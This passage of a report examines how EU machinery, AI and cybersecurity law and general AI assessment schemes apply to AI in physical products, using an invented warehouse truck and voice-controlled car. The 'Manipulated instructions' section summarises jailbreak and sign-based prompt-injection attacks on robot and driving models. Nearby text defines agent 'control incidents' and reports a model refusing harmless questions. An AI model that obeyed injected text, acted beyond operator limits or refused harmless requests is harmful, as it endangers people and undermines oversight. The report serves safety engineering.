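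The control system must also keep the truck within its defined task and movement space. A learning route optimiser could meet this requirement by using only the aisles on a fixed map. But it could still send every truck past the packing tables, so the manufacturer would also have to limit those trips or base its SIL calculation on the busiest permitted route.

Finally, someone must be able to correct the truck at all times to keep it safe. A stored copy of the last approved detector would help, but only once somebody notices that the new detector is worse.

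### Security updates that disturb tested behaviour

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, adds another reason to change the truck. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. This law, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation all cover a product's life after sale, and Van der Zwaan (2026), a manager at a company that sells software-testing tools, describes them as closely aligned. However, releasing a security update quickly can conflict with careful safety testing.

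Suppose a security patch makes the truck verify the origin of every camera image, which takes 0.05 seconds. The truck would then have to recognise an approaching person almost 3.9 metres away instead of 3.7. If the detector is reliable only up to 3.8 metres, the patch makes the truck more dangerous to people nearby, even though it protects against attackers. Leaving the vulnerability open could be worse, since an attacker might be able to disable the stop function on many trucks at once.

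The manufacturer can test a security patch much faster than a retrained detector because the patch leaves the detector's parameters unchanged. It can run the old and patched software on the same recordings overnight and check whether every score matches. Any difference would suggest that the patch has affected the image processing or the calculation. The manufacturer also has to measure the response time on the truck's own computer.

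This works best if the manufacturer leaves any retrained detector out of the update. Otherwise, it could not tell which change caused a difference. The Cyber Resilience Act helps by requiring security updates to be separate from functional ones where technically feasible. If the patch is too urgent for full testing, the manufacturer could also halve the truck's top speed for a few days. At that speed, the necessary detection distance would be only about 2 metres, even with the delay.

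The law also reduces some duplicate work, because high-risk AI that meets the relevant security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's security requirements. The Machinery Regulation's own requirements for protection against corruption and malicious interference start almost 11 months before the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties. Stakeholders asked in many position papers for a delay to align the dates, but the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records that in April the Commission expected no delay.

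### Medical devices

Medical devices remain in Section A, so the heart monitor has to meet both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. A notified body checks both sets of requirements in one procedure. Bodies that already work under medical-device law can also assess AI if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

A retraining that the AI Act exempts from a new assessment as a planned change could still have to wait for approval under medical-device law. Manufacturers generally need their notified body's approval for changes to an approved device that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. The heart monitor's manufacturer should try to agree the test plan with its notified body in advance, although this would not give it the same legal permission as an authorised plan in the United States.

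### Standards and guidance still missing

Manufacturers have few official documents to help them apply these rules. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation. In April, the Commission had nearly finished reviewing about 670 existing machinery standards and planned to list them with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. An existing truck standard could therefore still be useful for brakes and bumpers but give no presumption of compliance for the detector.

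Until machinery has its own harmonised AI standards, manufacturers can use those listed under the AI Act to demonstrate compliance with the corresponding machinery requirements. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, keeps a list of published standards that it expects manufacturers to use for the AI Act. However, a published standard gives a presumption of compliance only if its reference appears in the Official Journal.

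The Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation, which will not be legally binding, is also incomplete. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released four chapters by 11 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity but none on substantial modification. The editorial group had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions, which would be the obvious place to explain "self-evolving".

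The AI Act separately requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but sets no deadline. Guidelines on combining the AI Act with the product laws in Section A are due by 1 August 2027. The most useful guidance for the heart monitor's manufacturer would be an example of a planned retraining, detailed enough to show how precisely the manufacturer has to predict the new version's performance.

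### Double assessment or a gap?

Industry groups lobbied hard to move machinery to Section B. In PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, Hartmut Rauen of the German machinery association VDMA warns of "burdensome double regulation" and says uncertainty about the AI Act is delaying the use of industrial AI. The VDMA also argued during the negotiations that keeping the original rules would be better than a halfway solution, which might create more confusion.

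The complaint about double assessment is only partly convincing. Even before the amendment, the AI Act placed the assessment of AI in machinery within the existing product procedure, so a truck would not necessarily have needed two assessments. But its manufacturer would have had to work with two definitions of a safety component, two of substantial modification, and two sets of standards. A small company could spend a lot of time on these differences without making its trucks any safer. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) lists the machinery exclusion among the most contentious parts of the negotiations.

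The exclusion took effect before its replacement existed. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the change as a reorganisation of duties but notes that its effectiveness depends on the delegated acts. The move to Section B does not itself create a gap before August 2028, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for products would not have applied until then. A gap would open if the delegated acts were late or weaker than the requirements they replace.

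The more serious gap concerns frozen models, which Intertek says make up the vast majority of AI systems in use. The delegated acts will cover only AI that is high-risk under the AI Act, a status that depends on whether machinery law requires an outside assessment. If "self-evolving" is read narrowly, the frozen detector built into the truck would probably not have to be assessed by a notified body or meet the new AI requirements. It would still have to meet the general safety requirements, but the manufacturer could decide on its own that 10,000 test images were enough.

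The Commission could close this gap by adding trained safety functions to the Machinery Regulation's list of products that need a notified body. It may add a category that presents a serious risk and lacks harmonised standards, or for which risk-assessment methods are uncertain. A network that recognises people in front of a moving truck seems to meet these criteria, whether or not it continues to learn.

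## General AI assessment schemes applied to physical products

The warehouse truck's manufacturer may want an independent opinion on its detector even where the law doesn't require one. Several general AI assessment schemes are available, and most apply to any kind of AI, from credit scoring to chatbots. Management schemes assess an organisation, system schemes a particular AI application, and model evaluations a general-purpose model that many companies build into their products.

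This section uses a second invented example, a car that takes spoken requests, because the truck's small detector is not a general-purpose model. When the driver says "pull in by the pharmacy", a language model on a supplier's servers turns the sentence into a command, such as stopping at the kerb, and the car's driving software carries it out.

### Schemes that judge an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. European standards bodies adopted it without changes in March 2026.

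An organisation applying ISO 42001 first determines its role, for example as a developer or user of AI, and decides which activities its AI management system will cover. It then assesses the risks and the possible effects on people and society, and chooses controls. In a statement of applicability, it records which controls it included or excluded, and why. It then carries out internal audits and management reviews. To be certified, the organisation must show that its management system meets clauses 4 to 10 of the standard (Sajewski, *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?*, 2024).

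For the truck, a certificate would be decent evidence that somebody is responsible for the training data and that the company follows up on complaints. It would not show how many kneeling workers the detector misses, because the standard sets no limits on performance. The company also chooses the scope, so it could have the department that runs its customer-service chatbot certified and leave out the one that trains the detector. A buyer should therefore ask for the scope statement.

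According to the standard's introduction, AI that keeps learning changes its behaviour during use and needs special consideration. But the certificate does not refer to any particular version of the detector, so it can remain valid through every monthly update, even a bad one.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the actions under these functions are not a checklist and are not necessarily a sequence.

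The carmaker could use "govern" to decide who may switch the language model off, and "map" to list the people a wrong command might hurt. Under "measure" it would choose tests for misunderstood instructions, and under "manage" it would act on the results. I.S. Partners' *Core Functions* includes risks from third-party AI under "manage", so that function also covers the model's supplier. But the carmaker could claim to have followed the framework whether it tested the model on three sentences or 30,000.

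NIST is revising the 2023 version of its AI Risk Management Framework, but a planned supplement may help makers of physical products more than the revision does. In April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) outlined a profile for critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The uses listed by ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, include AI that degrades gracefully in adverse conditions and alerts a human supervisor. That is close to what the truck needs when its lens gets dirty, but the April document is only a concept note.

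### Schemes that judge a system

The machine-learning quality guideline from AIST, a Japanese research institute, comes closest to functional safety. Developers start with what the whole product must achieve and derive the qualities the AI component needs, such as safety, performance and fairness. They give each quality a level. For safety, the level depends on how severe the harm could be and whether a person could still avoid it. Higher levels call for more thorough checks of properties such as the coverage of the training data and the stability of the model.

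The guideline would lead to, for the truck, a list of postures and lighting conditions, with evidence that the data cover them. For the car, the list would instead cover accents, background noises and ambiguous requests, with similar evidence. The levels resemble SILs but do not translate into rates of dangerous failures per hour.

AI Verify, a toolkit from Singapore, is more practical. The user supplies a model, labelled test data and answers to questions about the development process. The software tests fairness, robustness and explainability, then produces a report without an overall pass mark. The toolkit suits the truck's detector, which gives a yes-or-no answer for each frame, and the manufacturer could use it to measure how much blur or noise the detector tolerates. A companion tool, Project Moonshot, could be used for the car. It sends sets of prompts to a language model and scores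 the answers.

The assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS covers fairness, human control, transparency, reliability, safety and data protection. In each area, developers estimate the possible harm, set measurable targets, describe their measures and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They then look for conflicts between the areas. For the truck, storing images of every near miss would improve reliability but intrude on the workers' privacy. Asking the car's driver to confirm every command would improve human control but add a distraction.

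The catalogue also covers changes over time, including drift, which makes it a good source of questions for a safety case. However, the developers set their own targets, so an assessor could not use the catalogue to judge whether one miss in ten million is strict enough.

### Schemes that judge a general-purpose model

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of highly capable models publish *frontier safety frameworks*. Under these frameworks, the developer tests whether a model could give substantial help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. If the results reach a threshold set in advance, the developer adds safeguards or delays the release. It usually publishes a report with its release decision. The frameworks address disasters much larger than a single road accident, so a model could pass all these tests and still confuse left with right, which could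 send a car into a cyclist's path.

Government institutes also test such models. The American one is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that the name follows an order of 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", though existing legal definitions stay the same for now.

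The institute co-wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with NIST, NSA and CISA. It covers agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's limits. The definition matters little for a model that can only choose from a few driving commands, but would matter a lot if the carmaker let the model install software or change the car's settings.

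Shared benchmarks allow comparisons between models. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, uses thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories and grades models from poor to excellent. It would show whether a car's assistant gives dangerous advice about weapons or self-harm, but not whether it treats "stop here" as a dangerous request on a motorway.

### What a physical product still needs

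The AIST and Fraunhofer schemes require developers to consider physical harm but leave most of the engineering to other standards. The other schemes provide even less of the following evidence.

| Missing evidence | Why it matters | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Link to physical hazards | Mistaking "no" for "go" is harmless in a chat but can move a car | Hazard analysis of the vehicle |
| Failure rate | 99% accuracy means little without knowing how often people are in the way | Video and fleet records |
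| Timing | At 50 km/h, a car travels about 42 metres while it waits three seconds for an answer | Measurements in the car, including with a poor connection |
| The compressed model | A score from a large server may not apply to the copy on the truck's chip | Tests on the chip |
| The rest of the control system | A correct detection does not help if the brakes fail | Functional safety assessment |

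An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a good AI Verify report and an excellent benchmark grade could all be accurate for a truck that takes too long to stop. A buyer who sees them might reasonably, but wrongly, think the truck is safe.

### Manipulated instructions

The general schemes address misuse better than functional safety practice does. Functional safety engineers consider foreseeable misuse, such as a worker riding on a forklift's forks, but mostly leave deliberate attacks to security standards. Those standards traditionally concentrate on access to the software, but an attacker may be able to manipulate a language model with words alone.

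RoboPAIR is an attack program that rewrites forbidden requests until a robot's language model accepts them. University of Pennsylvania researchers, who presented it at a robotics conference in 2025, tested it on a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a driving model, and it often succeeded in every attempt. CHAI, a later attack, places misleading text on signs in front of the camera. It succeeded in up to 82% of attempts against a vision-language driving system and 68% against a drone looking for a place to land. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but they still receive instructions in the same form as the text on signs.

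None of these attacks requires a part to malfunction. The camera reads the sign correctly and the model follows an instruction, as it normally does. A hazard analysis that lists how each part can fail could easily miss this, whereas testers using Project Moonshot would routinely try manipulated prompts. For the car, they should also try text that reaches the model indirectly, such as a calendar entry with a false destination. The truck's detector takes no instructions, so the comparable attack would be a printed pattern on clothing that makes the wearer hard to detect.

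Language models have also controlled robots poorly when no one was attacking them. In Butter-Bench (2025), Andon Labs had models direct a robot vacuum cleaner through household errands, such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the robot averaged 95%. The models struggled most with planning several movements in space and understanding what people wanted. These results are for models from 2025, and a much newer evaluation measures some of the underlying skills.

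### One success and consistent success

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four similar ones. The Google researchers put each question to each model six times and estimated how often the model would answer correctly in a single try, in at least one of four tries, and in all four. The strictest measure requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in total.

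| Model, at its highest tested effort | One try | At least once in four | Four out of four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

A safety function has to work every time it is needed, whereas a chatbot user can ask again after a bad answer. Each truck meets about 20,000 people a year, so a truck that recognised 97.8% of them would miss 440. SIL 2 allows one dangerous failure per truck in 200 years. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some models had got wrong, so the 97.8% does not predict performance in a warehouse. But even a perfect score would not be enough to show that a model meets SIL 2. With 3,264 correct answers, the upper limit on the error rate would still be about one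 in 1,100, and that assumes the repeated answers are independent.

The middle columns also show whether a model's errors are inconsistent or systematic, which affects how the product maker can deal with them. GPT-6 Luna gives both right and wrong answers in about a quarter of cases, so asking it several times and taking the majority answer could help. GPT-6.2 Astra gives mixed answers in only 0.4% of cases and is wrong all four times in 2.1%. Its remaining errors are mostly systematic, so asking again would only add delay.

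Even a different company's language model could share the weaknesses of the model it checks, like the truck's second camera network. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to correct them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. A carmaker therefore can't expect to fix a perception problem by giving the model more time to reason, and that time is rarely available in a moving car.

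The evaluation does not show that people are more reliable. Individual human testers correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set, fewer than the best models, and nobody tested whether they could get 16 in a row. Unlike a normal sensor, a model can also refuse to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 1.6% of runs, although the questions were harmless. A product has to treat a refusal as a missing output and have a safe response ready.

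### When the supplier replaces the model

If the carmaker tests its voice commands in spring and the supplier switches to another version of the language model in autumn, the test results may no longer apply. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* describes the same problem at power companies, where a supplier's update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing the recorded configuration that the company's change process checks.

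A car stays on the road for well over ten years, and an AI model it relies on may be replaced in that time. Kelly and colleagues ran into such a replacement during their study. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions in June and July 2026, but had to leave it out of the final evaluation because Google had by then retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

A newer version can also be better in general but worse for a particular product. At its highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra was more consistent than the older GPT-6 Astra, scoring 92.4% against 83.4% on the strictest measure. At low effort, which a carmaker might choose for faster answers, the newer model scored 74.3% and the older one 80.9%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the older model may not be better at that setting. Still, the carmaker could not assume that the improvement at the highest effort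 applied to its car.

The carmaker has four main ways to deal with this.

| Measure | What it achieves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning: requesting one exact version | Earlier test results stay relevant | The supplier retires the version, or changes settings or filters around it |
| Contract terms | Advance notice and time to test the replacement | A small customer may have little bargaining power, and the supplier may go out of business |
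| Repeat testing | Can reveal unannounced changes | Small or rare losses stay hidden, and cars use the new version before the test |
| Keeping the model out of safety functions | The main safety claim does not depend on the model | The model can still affect how often hazardous situations arise |

Pinning a model has to cover its settings as well as its version. The same version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 18 percentage points lower at its lowest effort setting than at its highest, so a supplier that changed the default effort could invalidate the carmaker's test results. The carmaker should specify the effort in every request and record it as part of the configuration. Storing the model in the car would pin it more permanently, but the car would need a powerful enough computer, and the carmaker would have to test the compressed copy and distribute security fixes itself.

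A useful contract would let the carmaker run the old and new versions of the model side by side for a fixed period. If testing takes six weeks and fixing a problem takes four more, 30 days' notice is too short. The contract should also require notice of changes to safety filters, since a new filter could make the model refuse a harmless request to pull over. If the new version fails the tests, the carmaker needs permission to keep the old one longer or a way to switch the function off.

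Repeat testing works as a backup. Suppose the carmaker sends the same 1,000 spoken instructions to the model every night and normally gets about 20 wrong commands. The number varies by four or five from night to night because the model doesn't always give the same answer to the same instruction. A jump to 40 would be obvious the next morning, but a rise to 25 could be chance. Comparing individual instructions over several nights would reveal more, for example that the model now always misunderstands "don't stop until after the bridge". In 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model had answered a familiar version of the question and ignored a changed detail, so the test set should include plenty of unusual instructions.

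Of the four measures, only keeping the model out of safety functions still protects people when the supplier gives no warning. In the car, the language model would choose from a short list of commands, and conventional software would check whether each one is safe at that moment. A request to stop on a motorway would fail the check. Emergency braking would take no input from the model, and the car would continue normally if the model did not respond. The truck's manufacturer could do the same with a remote vision model, which could send a request to slow down but could never cancel a stop.

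The safety case then has to cover any sequence of permitted commands, including unreasonable ones. Suppose one kerb stop in a million leads to a collision with a cyclist. If a new version of the model interprets vague remarks as requests to stop and doubles the number of stops, it also doubles the expected number of collisions, even though every stop passed the check. Like the truck's route optimiser, such a model would be at usage level C in TR 5469. The carmaker can limit the effect by having conventional software cap the number of stops per hour, and can then assume that maximum rate in its risk calculation.
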